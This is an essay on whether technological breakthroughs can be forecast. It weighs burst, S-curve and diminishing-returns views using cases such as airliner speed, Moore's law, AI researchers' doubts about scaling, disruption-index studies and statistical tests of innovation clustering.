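The hardest gaps to forecast occur when nobody has asked the right question. Several optical effects that helped establish the wave theory of light, such as the colours of thick plates, had been known for years, but scientists had grouped them with effects they already understood. Kuhn noticed that the people who invent new paradigms are almost always very young or very new to the field, and he thought this was because they were less committed to its rules. Researchers who haven't found the right question can still publish often and make steady improvements, so they have no reason to expect a revolution.

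A combination of these causes can produce a burst. Once the missing piece arrives, everything that depended on it becomes possible at once. Rosenberg and his colleagues found that airliners improved in such waves, each combining several new advances with the best of the old ones. They listed the all-metal wing, the pressurised cabin, the jet engine and the swept wing among the breakthroughs, and wrote that these "occur rarely". Between breakthroughs, gains came from combining many modest advances in engines, materials and aerodynamics.

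### Lanier against Kurzweil

In a 2000 reply to Kurzweil, Jaron Lanier described the history of science as "punctuated equilibria." In his view, physics had a burst of new data and insight around 1900 and had not yet had another, while biology was in the middle of one. He accepted that exponential growth happens but thought it was local and temporary. His example was dinosaurs, which probably grew larger and larger in an arms race. Extrapolating that growth would have predicted descendants tall enough to touch the Moon, but the race ended, perhaps because of an impact from space, and other kinds of competition replaced it.

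Lanier also argued that computers getting faster and cheaper didn't mean computer science was improving at the same rate. In *One Half a Manifesto*, published by Edge, he wrote that he saw no evidence that Moore's law could outpace the problems of software "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements".

Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, answered that being larger may or may not help an animal, but cheaper computing is always an advantage, so people keep pursuing it. He also argued that software was improving exponentially. Teams of three or four people at his companies could do in a few months what 25 years earlier had taken a dozen or more people at least a year. If "a few months" means three, productivity rose about fourteenfold, doubling every six or seven years, which is close to his own estimate of six. But he estimated that hardware doubled every year, so on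 his figures it improves 64-fold in the time software productivity doubles, which is close to Lanier's point. Writing programs faster is also an application of computer science, and it could speed up for decades without a new idea about what programs can do.

Kurzweil's better argument was that experts inside a field underestimate exponentials, a habit he called "engineer's pessimism". In 1985, he wrote, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome and doubted that anyone could finish it in fifteen years. At a constant speed it would have taken 10,000 years, but if the speed doubled every year, it would take a little over thirteen. Researchers did produce a draft of the genome by 2000, mainly by automating and scaling up a method of reading DNA that Frederick Sanger had published in 1977. The example is therefore strong evidence that application can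 accelerate, but it provides little evidence about the timing of breakthroughs.

Kurzweil's general reply to the bursts view was his chain of S-curves, in which many successive bursts add up to a smooth curve. If breakthroughs arrive at random and average m per decade, the number in a given decade typically differs from m by about the square root of m. An economy that draws on an average of 100 breakthroughs a decade will usually get between 90 and 110, so its progress will look smooth. A field that averages one a decade will often get none. Lanier can therefore be right about single fields and Kurzweil about broad totals, but a smooth total doesn't help predict when a particular breakthrough will arrive.

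### The plane that stopped getting faster

Passenger speed is a good test of whether a new S-curve reliably follows the last, because for more than a century one did. According to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes*, a steamship took more than ten days to cross the Atlantic in the late 1830s, about six by the 1870s and four by the 1950s. Propeller airliners made the trip in about eleven hours from 1945, with two stops. Jets cut it to eight hours in 1958 and began to fly direct in the 1960s. Crossing times for ordinary passengers have barely changed since.

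Speed records for crossing the Atlantic show a similar pattern. In a list compiled by the research group AI Impacts, the record rose from 106 knots in 1919, on the first non-stop flight, to 288 in 1945, 1,035 in 1973 and 1,569 in 1974, when an American SR-71 spy plane set the record that still stands. Over that period it doubled about every fourteen years. Had the trend continued, the record in 2026 would be around 20,000 knots, faster than a satellite in low orbit.

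Passenger numbers don't support Kurzweil's explanation that communications had met most of the need for transport. According to the World Bank, airlines carried about 310 million people in 1970 and more than four billion in 2019. Planes got no faster even though people wanted to travel far more.

But the bursts view doesn't explain the stall very well either, at least if it blames a shortage of insight, because engineers already had the next technology. Concorde carried paying passengers at about twice the speed of sound from 1976 until 2003, when high costs and heavy fuel use ended the service. American regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of sonic booms. They did not propose lifting the ban until July 2026, and then only for flights whose booms are faint at ground level (National Law Review, *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights*, 2026).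 Airlines have also had good reasons to fly slower. A University of Cambridge study found that flying about 15% slower would cut fuel use by 5–7% and add some 50 minutes to an Atlantic crossing (Robson, *Why your flight could take longer in the future*, 2025).

Progress also shifted from speed to seating capacity. Rosenberg and his colleagues measured an airliner's productivity as its speed multiplied by its number of seats, and the generation that began with the Boeing 747 in 1970 raised productivity mainly by adding seats. Passenger speed shows that a trend can continue through three or four changes of technology and still stop because the next technology, though available, costs too much. A forecaster who extended the speed trend in 1974 would have been wrong about speed but roughly right that air travel would keep improving.

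### The claim that AI needs a new paradigm

Several prominent AI researchers think that today's methods are on one S-curve and human-level AI is on another. They are mostly talking about large language models, which learn by predicting text and have improved largely because companies trained bigger ones on more data.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, has held this view for years. In March 2025, while still Meta's chief AI scientist, he said at a conference held by the chipmaker Nvidia that he was no longer very interested in language models, and was more interested in machines that understand the physical world, have lasting memory, reason and plan. That November he announced that he was leaving Meta to start a company that would build "world models", systems that learn to predict the effects of actions.

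Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wants a larger change than LeCun does. He has long argued for combining neural networks with systems that manipulate explicit symbols and rules. In *The New York Times* in September 2025, a month after OpenAI released GPT-5, he argued that making models bigger would not lead to AGI and that researchers should take more ideas from the study of the human mind. According to Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, LeCun thinks the first AGIs may still be deep learning systems, while Marcus expects deep learning's insights to be only part of what AGI requires.

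Ilya Sutskever changed his mind about scaling, the strategy of training larger models on more data with more compute. As a co-founder and chief scientist of OpenAI, he was among its strongest believers. In November 2024 he told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a mass of text, had levelled off. A year later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and that the field was now returning to research, with much larger computers. His main complaint was that models generalise far worse than people do. They pass difficult tests and then make elementary mistakes, and they need vastly more examples to learn a skill. He guessed that a system which learns as well as a person was five to twenty years away, and said that current approaches would "go some distance and then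 peter out". A few days later he clarified on social media that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that something important would still be missing.

Sutskever's clarified claim is more careful than "AI has hit a wall", and it has held up better. Anyone who expected language models to level off soon after 2025 has to explain why the models' time horizon was then doubling every few months. LeCun can reply that METR's tasks are mostly software, which has little to do with the physical world. Sutskever expected current methods to go "some distance" and then peter out, but he gave no date. The weakness of his clarified claim is that steady improvement on tests doesn't count against it. It is hard to say in advance what would, except a system built with current methods that learns new skills as efficiently as a person.

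Sutskever is describing an anomaly like those in the older cases, one that researchers can see but have not explained. This is more hopeful than if nobody had noticed the problem, because people can work on it deliberately, and he has founded a company, Safe Superintelligence, to do so. Kuhn's examples suggest that a breakthrough can come less than a year or more than a century after researchers notice an anomaly. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks that even a paradigm as novel as the Transformer was could come within a few years.

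## The case that breakthroughs are getting harder to make

On the third reading of the history of technology, steady progress depends on ever more research effort. If that is right, a smooth curve is an unreliable guide to future progress, because the trend will slow when companies stop adding researchers, even if nobody has reached a physical limit.

Economists start from an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

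Many models of economic growth assume that research productivity is constant, so that a fixed number of researchers could sustain exponential growth forever. Bloom, Jones and colleagues tested that assumption in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Suppose 1,000 researchers raise a crop's yield by 2% in a year, and forty years later it takes 10,000 to achieve the same growth rate. Research productivity has then fallen to a tenth of what it was.

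The economists measured the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the pay of skilled workers. This gives the number of skilled workers the spending could have paid for, so it also reflects money spent on laboratories and equipment.

### More researchers for the same doubling

Bloom and colleagues' clearest example of research getting harder is Moore's law. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In their 2017 working paper, they estimate that research productivity in this field fell by 6.8% a year.

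An equation that one of them, Charles Jones, had proposed in 1995 explains how this could happen:

growth rate = δ × S / A^β

Here A is the level of the technology, S is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and β is how quickly research gets harder as the technology advances. If β is zero, research productivity never changes. If it is above zero, growth stays steady only while S grows β times as fast as A. For chips β is about 0.2, so each doubling needs about 14% more researchers than the one before. Over four decades, that compounds to the 18-fold increase.

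The same equation suggests that if the industry had kept its early 1970s staffing, each doubling would have taken 14% longer than the last, and it would have managed about ten doublings in the time it took to make 21. A forecaster who extends Moore's law therefore has to assume that research effort will keep growing, whether from people or AI.

Crops show a similar pattern. According to What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, research on corn and soybean yields grew more than twentyfold counting only breeding and genetic engineering, or sixfold if work on pesticides and fertilisers is included, but yields grew no faster. Cotton and wheat are partial exceptions, because their yields kept growing for long periods with roughly constant research. Overall, research productivity for seed yields fell by about 5% a year.

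Medicine is harder to measure, because a discovery about one disease often helps with others. Bloom and his colleagues compared the number of publications and clinical trials on a disease, such as cancer or heart disease, with the years of life that patients gained. Research productivity fell at about the same rate as it did for crops. But during some periods, mostly before 1990, the years of life gained per trial or publication held steady or rose.

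The decline also appeared in more than 85% of the American firms they examined, although sales and employment are crude measures of innovation. Tamay Besiroglu found a similar pattern in machine learning in a 2020 thesis. Research effort in computer vision grew about tenfold, but improvement on the field's standard tests didn't speed up.

### Old fields and new ones

Moore's law mostly describes progress in applying an existing technology, and a field near the top of its S-curve should need more effort for each gain. Falling research productivity within each field would do little harm if people kept opening new fields to replace the old ones, as they did with steam, electricity, the combustion engine and semiconductors.

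The economists tested this possibility with data for the whole American economy, where the effect of any new field should appear. They measured growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. Since the 1930s the effective number of researchers has grown 23-fold, while productivity growth has fallen by a little less than half. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of 41. New fields have kept appearing, but not fast enough to keep growth steady without far more researchers.

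This part of the study bears most directly on breakthroughs and is also the roughest. Total factor productivity would fall in the same way whether breakthroughs had become rarer or smaller, or companies had become worse at using them.

The case studies, by contrast, may measure the wrong output. Much crop research now aims to make plants resist pests or drought, which barely raises yields in a good year. What's New Under the Sun acknowledges this but argues that it probably can't explain the whole decline. For corn research to be as productive as ever, the share aimed at raising yields would have to have fallen by 83–95%.

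Another objection is that nobody should expect a fixed number of researchers to produce exponential growth. A chef who invents one recipe a year adds 10% to a book of ten recipes but only 1% to a book of a hundred, though the chef is just as productive. Bloom and his colleagues partly concede this, writing that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" But that is the question that matters for a forecaster who extends a percentage trend.

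### Patents per dollar are rising

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) dispute the link between growth and ideas. They matched patents to census records for all American firms and found that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose from 1977 to 2017. Among publicly listed firms, which much earlier work had relied on, patents per dollar fell, but breakthrough patents per dollar rose.

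Increases in research spending also seem to produce more patents than they used to. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its research spending by 10% typically got about 2.6% more patents, and by 2016 it got about 4.8% more. Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link was strongest in the most recent years. But growth unrelated to a firm's own patents weakened. Fort and her colleagues mention regulation, market structure and weaker spillovers between firms as possible reasons.

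Patents are an imperfect count of ideas because firms can start to patent more readily or split one idea into several patents. The study allows for changes that affected all firms at once, but it misses ideas that nobody patents. It also doesn't affect the evidence on chips, because transistor density measures the technology directly, though it does weaken the inference from economy-wide data that ideas are getting harder to find. If firms still find ideas at the old rate but get less growth overall, the problem may be in applying them.

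### Exponential effort and linear understanding

François Chollet, an AI researcher, was more pessimistic in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012) than Bloom and his colleagues, who describe growing effort that sustains exponential growth. Chollet argued that exponentially growing effort has sustained only linear progress, a constant amount of new understanding each year. By his figures, the number of scientists doubled about every fifty years from 1500 to 1900 and then grew tenfold every fifty years. Yet he thought physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940. He also judged that knowledge of algorithms had become only a few times broader since 1960, while computers had become a million times faster.

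He thinks this happens because the first people in a field make the easy, important discoveries. To illustrate, he simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrived one at a time, each with the same total amount of effort available, and chose the remaining discoveries that gave them the most impact. On average, the first researcher's discoveries had a total impact of 801, the second's 310 and the third's 246.

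Chollet concluded that research gets exponentially harder, so that exponential growth in effort produces only linear progress, but his numbers don't quite support this. The second researcher achieves 39% as much as the first, and the third achieves 79% as much as the second. In an exponential decline, those percentages would be the same. In a pool of discoveries like his, total impact grows roughly as the square root of total effort while easy discoveries remain. If the number of researchers grew exponentially, knowledge would follow an S-curve, growing exponentially at half the rate at first and then leveling off as the pool emptied.

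Chollet accepted that paradigm shifts open new pools of discoveries, but he assumed that the shifts also come from a finite pool and get harder to find. His model can't be used to test that assumption, which is the main question. He acknowledged that his historical evidence was based on impressions, and he later added a note pointing to a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen for data. They had asked scientists to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries from different decades. In the scientists' judgement, the most important breakthroughs had come at a nearly constant rate, even though spending on science had grown enormously.

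### Innovations per person

In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at an American naval research centre, analysed 7,198 events between 1453 and 2003 from a reference book on the history of science and technology. He divided the number of events per year by world population and fitted a bell-shaped curve. The curve peaked in 1873, and he projected that in 2024 the rate would fall below three events a year per billion people, the highest rate of the Dark Ages. He inferred that humanity had already reached about 85% of the economically feasible level of technology.

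Huebner measured innovations per person per year, not total innovations per year. He wrote that the twentieth century had more innovations than the nineteenth, but that population had grown by a larger proportion. His fitted formula implies a total of about 23 innovations in 1873, a peak of about 41 a year around 1980, and about 23 again in 2024. His "Dark Age" year, 2024, would therefore have about as many innovations as 1873, when the per-person rate peaked, from nearly six times as many people.

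The choice of denominator matters a great deal. *Discussion of Huebner Article* (Modis, 2005) describes the claim as being about the percentage of people who produce innovations. That percentage falls whenever population grows fastest in places where few people have the chance to invent. Huebner saw this problem and checked his result against American patents per American resident, which peaked in 1916.

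The patent rate then recovered, which weakened his argument. *Creative Accounting* (Bailey 2005) reports that patents per person had fallen by half by 1985 but were back to 75% of the peak in 1999. John Smart, who ran a think tank on accelerating change, pointed out that the latest figures had reached 95%.

Smart also argued that the compilers of such lists overlook much current progress because it happens "under the hood", in design software and automated production, where few people see it. A Model T and a Toyota Prius are both cars, but they contain very different technology. Huebner answered that an event too small for historians of technology to notice is probably minor, as *Entering a dark age of innovation* (Adler, 2005) reports. In effect, Smart was describing the application of technology while Huebner was trying to count breakthroughs, although Huebner's list also included 37 separate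 events involving space shuttle missions.

Kurzweil called the list arbitrary, but his own milestone chart also depends on lists. Historians tend to remember recent events better, which should, if anything, have hidden a decline like the one Huebner reported. However, compilers may need decades to recognise which recent inventions matter.

A larger list casts doubt on the starting point of Huebner's forecast, a worldwide peak in innovation in the 1870s. In *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract 54,079 innovations up to 1999 from Wikipedia. They found that world innovations per person have increased enormously over the very long run. During the twentieth century, innovations per person rose steadily in the United States but stagnated in many European countries. Neither list covers 2024, so nobody can check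 Huebner's forecast against the data he used.

### S-curves and their ceilings

Modis expected a long, slow decline after a peak in the 1990s. He argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that every natural exponential is the early part of an S-curve. When a logistic curve reaches 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only 15% higher, so the two are just becoming distinguishable.

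Modis argued that a process can't seriously affect society until it has completed about a tenth of its growth, so a technology that is already transforming society can perhaps grow only another seven- to fourteenfold. Against Kurzweil's chain of S-curves, he argued that the chain is itself part of a larger S-curve, which will also level off.

Unlike most critics of exponential forecasts, Modis published numbers and dates.

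| Quantity | Modis's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| US internet users | Already at a ceiling of 72% of the population | About 92% |
| Internet users outside the US and the EU | A ceiling of 33% in ten years | About two-thirds by 2024 |
| Transistors per processor | Less than 8 times the 2012 level, with a ceiling by the late 2020s | About 30 times the 2012 level by 2023 |
| US economic output | Progressively slower growth from 2013 | About 2.5% a year in 2013–2024, against 1.8% in 2001–2012 |
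| Windows versions | Shorter and shorter lives after Windows XP | Windows 10 lasted longer than XP before its successor appeared |
| Next milestone on the scale of the internet | 2033 | Still open |

The transistor comparison uses Intel's 2012 Poulson processor, which has 3.1 billion transistors, and Apple's 2023 M3 Max, which has 92 billion. The comparison of economic growth makes the later period look better than it should, because the earlier one includes the financial crisis. Even so, the forecasts whose dates have passed all predicted ceilings that were too low or too early.

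Modis's S-curve for American AIDS deaths was more accurate. He fitted it to data up to 1988, and it put the ceiling at 2.3% of all deaths, which agreed with data for the next decade. The method can work when the limit is intrinsic to the process, but technology often changes the limit. Modis also fitted an S-curve to American oil production, but horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing later raised annual output well above its 1970 peak.

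Modis was right to reject exponential growth, however. The exponential he fitted to his list of cosmic and human milestones predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, then one every six days by 2022, and infinite change within a year. If the AI systems of the early 2020s count as the next milestone, it came more than a decade later than the exponential predicted and about a decade earlier than the S-curve predicted. S-curves are a good reason to expect exponential growth to end, but Modis's record shows that they help little in predicting when.

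### Whether papers and patents have become less disruptive

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk published a study in *Nature* of 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They used the consolidation–disruption (CD) index, which measures whether later work builds on a paper together with its predecessors or cites the paper alone. For the five years after publication,

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

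where F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only the references. If F is 12, B is 4 and R is 24, the index is 8/40, or 0.2. The maximum is 1, for work that makes its predecessors irrelevant, and the minimum is −1. Average scores fell steeply after 1945. In the physical sciences, for example, they went from 0.36 to about zero by 2010.

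Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found a flaw in this result. A paper with no recorded references has no B or R, so it scores exactly 1 once anyone cites it. The 2023 study's averages included about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with that score, but a bug in the plotting software left them out of the charts that would have revealed them. Most had no recorded references. Holst and his colleagues opened 100 papers and 100 patents with none recorded and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references. These database errors were more common in older records and made older work look more disruptive.

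*Nature* published their criticism in August 2026, with a reply from Park, Leahey and Funk. VUB (2026), the critics' university, reported that correcting the errors removes "almost the entire decline". INSEAD, the business school where Park works, called the remaining decline large.

In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), Park, Leahey and Funk applied their critics' correction to their own data and still found that papers' disruptiveness scores fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. That is less than a quarter of the original fall in the physical sciences. But most papers score close to zero, so a shift of 0.082 is enough to move a median paper to the 93rd percentile, and it is nearly as large as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel winner's. Patents kept a larger share of their original decline than papers did.

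Park and his colleagues also found problems in the database the critics mainly used. About a fifth of the entries they could match were not research, including editorials, obituaries and 456 *For Dummies* guides. This weakens the critics' estimate of how many references are missing, but not their point that the CD index scores a paper as highly disruptive when its reference list is missing.

Citation inflation also weakens the index, as Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) argue in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*. As scientists publish more and cite more, R tends to grow. If R in the example above rises from 24 to 64, the score halves from 0.2 to 0.1, although the paper is no less original. Their reanalysis found that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015, according to The Economist. The original study's *Peer Review File* shows that one referee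 raised a similar worry before publication. Another noted that the scores for the physical sciences had been stable since 1980, and those for patents since about 2000, so even the original charts gave little evidence of a recent slowdown.

*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which found a decline in disruptiveness. Park, Leahey and Funk are among the authors, and many of the studies use some version of the same index and may share its faults. Evidence that doesn't use citations is more helpful here. One of the listed studies, based on the wording of American patents, found that their disruptive potential had dropped to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. The exceptions tend to come from young or fast-changing fields. AI papers became more disruptive after 2014, for instance, although a separate study found that AI patents had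 become less disruptive over two decades.

In one of the listed studies, which covers 41 million papers, the share with a positive disruption score fell from nearly half in 1965 to under a fifth in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. Taken at face value, this means a much larger research effort is producing highly disruptive papers at about the same rate. If missing references inflated the older counts, as Holst and his colleagues argue, the true number of highly disruptive papers has gone up.

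## Whether past breakthroughs cluster in time or make performance jump

Dated records can test some of the claims in the three readings of history. If breakthroughs come in bursts, lists of major inventions should show more clustering than chance would produce. If breakthroughs are accelerating, the inventions on those lists should become much more frequent towards the present. If a breakthrough suddenly raises a technology's performance, long performance records should contain jumps. Economists have tested the lists since the 1970s, and the research group AI Impacts has looked for jumps in the performance records.

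### Mensch's clusters

In 1939 the economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that capitalist economies grow in waves of about fifty years, and that radical innovations start each upswing. Simon Kuznets replied a year later that the theory required these innovations to cluster in time, which Schumpeter had not shown. Economists mostly did not pursue the question until 1975, when Gerhard Mensch published a list of "basic innovations" (those that open new industries or renew old ones) and their dates. Kleinknecht (1987) gives examples of basic innovations that include products such as television, penicillin and the helicopter, and processes such as catalytic petrol cracking and oxygen steelmaking.

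Mensch found narrow clusters of innovations in the depressions of the 1880s and 1930s. He explained them by a "depression trigger", in which companies take the risk of applying new ideas only when profits from existing products fall. Lists like Mensch's date an innovation by its first commercial success, which can come long after the invention, and Mensch found that inventions were spread more randomly. So even if he was right, the clusters reflect when companies chose to apply new ideas, and researchers may have had those ideas at a steadier pace.

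John Clark, Christopher Freeman and Luc Soete criticised Mensch's data in 1981. He had relied on a 1958 book about the sources of invention, whose compilers did not intend it as a representative sample and were more interested in inventions than in innovations. In the 1987 working paper *Are there Schumpeterian Waves of Innovations?*, Kleinknecht accepted much of this criticism but defended the looser claim that innovations come in broad waves.

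Kleinknecht combined three lists, 311 innovations in all, and counted an innovation two or three times if more than one list included it. He reasoned that compilers who disagree about much else are probably right about the cases they share. Before the middle of the nineteenth century he found very little sign of waves. After that he found two, each running 10–15 years ahead of an upswing in the economy. In one of the three lists, the average number of innovations per year went as follows:

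| Period | Kleinknecht's label | Innovations per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1861–1881 | weak | 0.86 |
| 1881–1901 | strong | 1.76 |
| 1901–1927 | weak | 0.81 |
| 1927–1962 | strong | 1.44 |
| 1962–1972 | weak | 1.27 |

By Kleinknecht's test, all but the last of the differences between neighbouring periods were too large to be due to chance. About a thousand "breakthrough" patents, mostly British, showed the same pattern more weakly. Kleinknecht conceded that nobody can prove a regular cycle from so few waves.

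### What chance alone would produce

Random events also bunch together, so even with a twofold swing we have to test whether innovations bunch more than they would under a Poisson process. Silverberg (2003) notes in *Long Waves* that much of the earlier work missed this. Kleinknecht and others used tests designed for quantities that follow a bell curve, but yearly counts of innovations are small whole numbers, often zero.

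In a Poisson process, the variance of the yearly counts (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean. Suppose a decade brings 20 innovations, or 2 a year. Counts of 1, 3, 0, 2, 4, 2, 1, 4, 0 and 3 have a variance of 2, which is what chance would produce on average. Counts of 0, 0, 7, 1, 0, 0, 8, 3, 0 and 1 have a variance of 8.4. Statisticians call a variance above the mean overdispersion, and it is the simplest sign of clustering.

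Kleinknecht's published averages and standard deviations are enough to test the list in the table for clustering. Over 1861–1972, the variance is about 1.3 times the mean. A Poisson process observed for that long would usually give a ratio between about 0.75 and 1.25, so the list is slightly more clustered than expected by chance. Within three of the five periods, the variance is slightly below the mean.

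A rising arrival rate can also produce overdispersion without any clustering. If innovations arrive at random, averaging 1 a year for fifty years and 3 a year for the next fifty, the yearly counts over the century have a mean of 2 but a variance of 3. Tests for bursts therefore have to remove the long-run trend first.

The choice of periods is also a problem. Kleinknecht used the economy's upswings and downswings, shifted twelve years earlier, and got similar results with shifts of ten and fifteen years. Silverberg and D. Lehnert objected in 1993 that dividing a series this way may pick out stretches that were busy or quiet by chance, and a stretch picked for being busy will have a high average.

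### Clusters without a rhythm

Silverberg and Lehnert allowed for a changing arrival rate in their own tests and found that it had grown by between 0.5% and 1% a year, depending on the list of innovations, so that it doubled every 70 to 140 years. The arrival of major innovations did accelerate, but very slowly. Kurzweil's claim that paradigm shifts become twice as frequent every decade would require growth of about 7% a year.

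Silverberg and Lehnert greatly reduced the overdispersion by removing the trend, but did not eliminate it. Silverberg and Verspagen (2003) examined the remaining overdispersion in *Breaking the waves*. They merged two of the existing lists, counting each innovation once and using the earlier date where the lists disagreed. They then compared a plain Poisson model with a negative binomial model, in which the arrival rate varies randomly from year to year. The negative binomial model fitted significantly better, even after they allowed the trend to curve.

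So the clustering is real. They tested whether it recurred at regular intervals, and whether a busy year made the next one more likely to be busy, as it would if one innovation set off others. They found evidence of neither. They concluded that economists who attribute long waves in the economy to clusters of innovations had "stretched the statistical evidence too far".

This makes the clustering almost useless for forecasting. After a year with many innovations, a forecaster can't infer that the next will also have many, or that a lull must follow. The clustering only widens the margin of error. At 1.2 innovations a year, a Poisson process produces about 12 in a decade, give or take 3.5. If the variance is 1.3 times the mean, the margin rises to about 4.

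However, these tests are weaker evidence against the bursts view than they may seem. The lists cover all technology, so if cement had a burst while glass was quiet, the total would hide both. Tushman and Anderson's eras of ferment occurred within single industries, and the world totals don't rule them out. With only one or two innovations in a typical year, a modest knock-on effect would also be hard to detect. Compilers often date the same innovation a few years apart, which blurs short clusters but could hardly hide waves that last for decades.

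Silverberg and Verspagen also suggested how clusters could form without any cycle behind them. Their *A Percolation Model of Innovation in Complex Technology* represents technology as a space that inventors search at random near what they already know. Silverberg reports that clusters form on their own in this model and are stronger for more radical innovations. This may explain why patent counts are fairly smooth while lists of great inventions are jumpy. The sizes of innovations in the model are also very unequal, as they are in reality, so Silverberg thinks it is a mistake to divide innovations sharply into radical and incremental.

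### Cycles of five to sixty-one years

Not everyone accepted that the clusters had no rhythm. De Groot and Franses (2005), in *Cycles in basic innovations*, took Silverberg and Verspagen's own series, which covers the 213 years from 1764 to 1976, and fitted this model to it:

arrival rate in year t = exp[a + bt + Σ (cᵢ sin(2πt/Lᵢ) + dᵢ cos(2πt/Lᵢ))]

The term bt is the long-run trend, and each sine and cosine pair is a cycle that repeats every Lᵢ years. They reported five cycles, of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. Their estimated trend of about 1% a year is at the top of Silverberg and Lehnert's range. That trend alone raises the arrival rate from about 0.3 innovations a year in 1764 to 2.8 in 1976.

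The trend is easier to believe than the cycles. To find the cycles, de Groot and Franses ran 66 regressions, each with a different cycle length, and kept the lengths where the fit was best. A search like that will also find cycles that fit well in random data. If the 66 tests were independent, about three would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. In the final model, the 13-year and 34-year cycles are not statistically significant even before correcting for the search. The 61-year cycle has the strongest support, but the record covers only three and a half of those cycles.

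De Groot and Franses compared their combined cycle with Kondratieff waves, the fifty-year waves in the economy that Schumpeter wrote about. Low points in innovation coincided with low points in the economy early in the record, but after 1883 the relationship reversed. They call the reversal an interesting topic for research, though the two series may simply have no stable connection. They also point out that the cycle lengths are close to the Fibonacci numbers 5, 13, 21, 34 and 55, but it is hard to think of a reason why innovation would follow those numbers.

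Their 61-year cycle last peaked in 1941, so it should have peaked again in about 2002. Ma and Yang (2025), in *Technology-Driven Market Concentration through Idea Allocation*, a paper on the American Economic Association's 2026 conference programme, give some evidence on that period. They measure the novelty of American patents granted in each year as

novelty = F / (F + B)

where F is the number of citations those patents received in the following five years, and B is the number they made to patents from the previous five. If later patents build heavily on a year's patents, which themselves drew little on recent work, the score is high. The index peaked in the mid-1980s, in the mid-1990s and, less strongly, in the early 2010s, around a declining long-run trend. The years around 2002 fall in a lull of about 17 years between the last two peaks.

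Kleinknecht's forecast was more accurate than the 61-year cycle's. In 1987 he expected a new surge of radical innovations in the 1980s and 1990s, and two of the three peaks fall in those decades. But he forecast one broad wave, and Ma and Yang find a trough in the middle of it, around 1990.

Three peaks in forty years are too few to establish a regular cycle, and Ma and Yang don't claim one. In their economic model, the novelty of each period is a random shock. The waves may also look smooth partly because of the method. Silverberg mentions the Slutzky effect, in which repeated moving averages make random numbers look cyclical. Ma and Yang averaged their index over three years. They found the same pattern without averaging, but their five-year citation windows also blend neighbouring years. Two measures based on the wording of patents rise and fall at about the same times as the index, which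 is good evidence that the waves don't just reflect citation habits.

The dispute remains unresolved. Kleinknecht and van der Panne (2006), in *Who was right?*, reanalysed several lists of major innovations and concluded that Schumpeter's idea of clusters had considerable merit. Both sides find more bunching than a constant Poisson process would produce, but they disagree about whether the bunches form long waves, and the record since 1860 contains only two such waves.

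### Ten leaps worth a century

Lists of inventions don't show how much performance improved, but AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially expanded up to 2020) measures this directly. The researchers collected 38 long data series in about 21 areas, including ship size, building height, book production, explosives and chess programs. For each new data point, they compared actual progress with the progress expected from the earlier trend, and expressed the difference in years.

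For example, suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new device that reaches 800 adds 200 units, or 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five of those years have already passed, so the discontinuity is worth 95 years. The researchers counted discontinuities of more than 10 years and called those of at least 100 years large. They called a discontinuity robust if they judged by eye that the old trend was clear enough to make the break convincing.

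They found 88 discontinuities of more than ten years, but judged only 20 of them robust. Ten events produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust:

| Event | Measure | Years of progress in one step |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| *Great Eastern*, launched 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
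| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
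| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

On average, 14% of the progress in a record came from these very large steps. Twelve of the 38 records had at least one, and in those the share was 38%. The average record had such a step about every thousand years.

These figures are probably too high for technology in general. AI Impacts searched for jumps and offered bounties for good examples, so it calls its results something like an upper bound. Four of the ten events also come from three closely related records, the speeds at which passengers, messages and weapons crossed the Atlantic. However, the researchers examined some records for only part of their history and may have missed jumps in the periods they left out.

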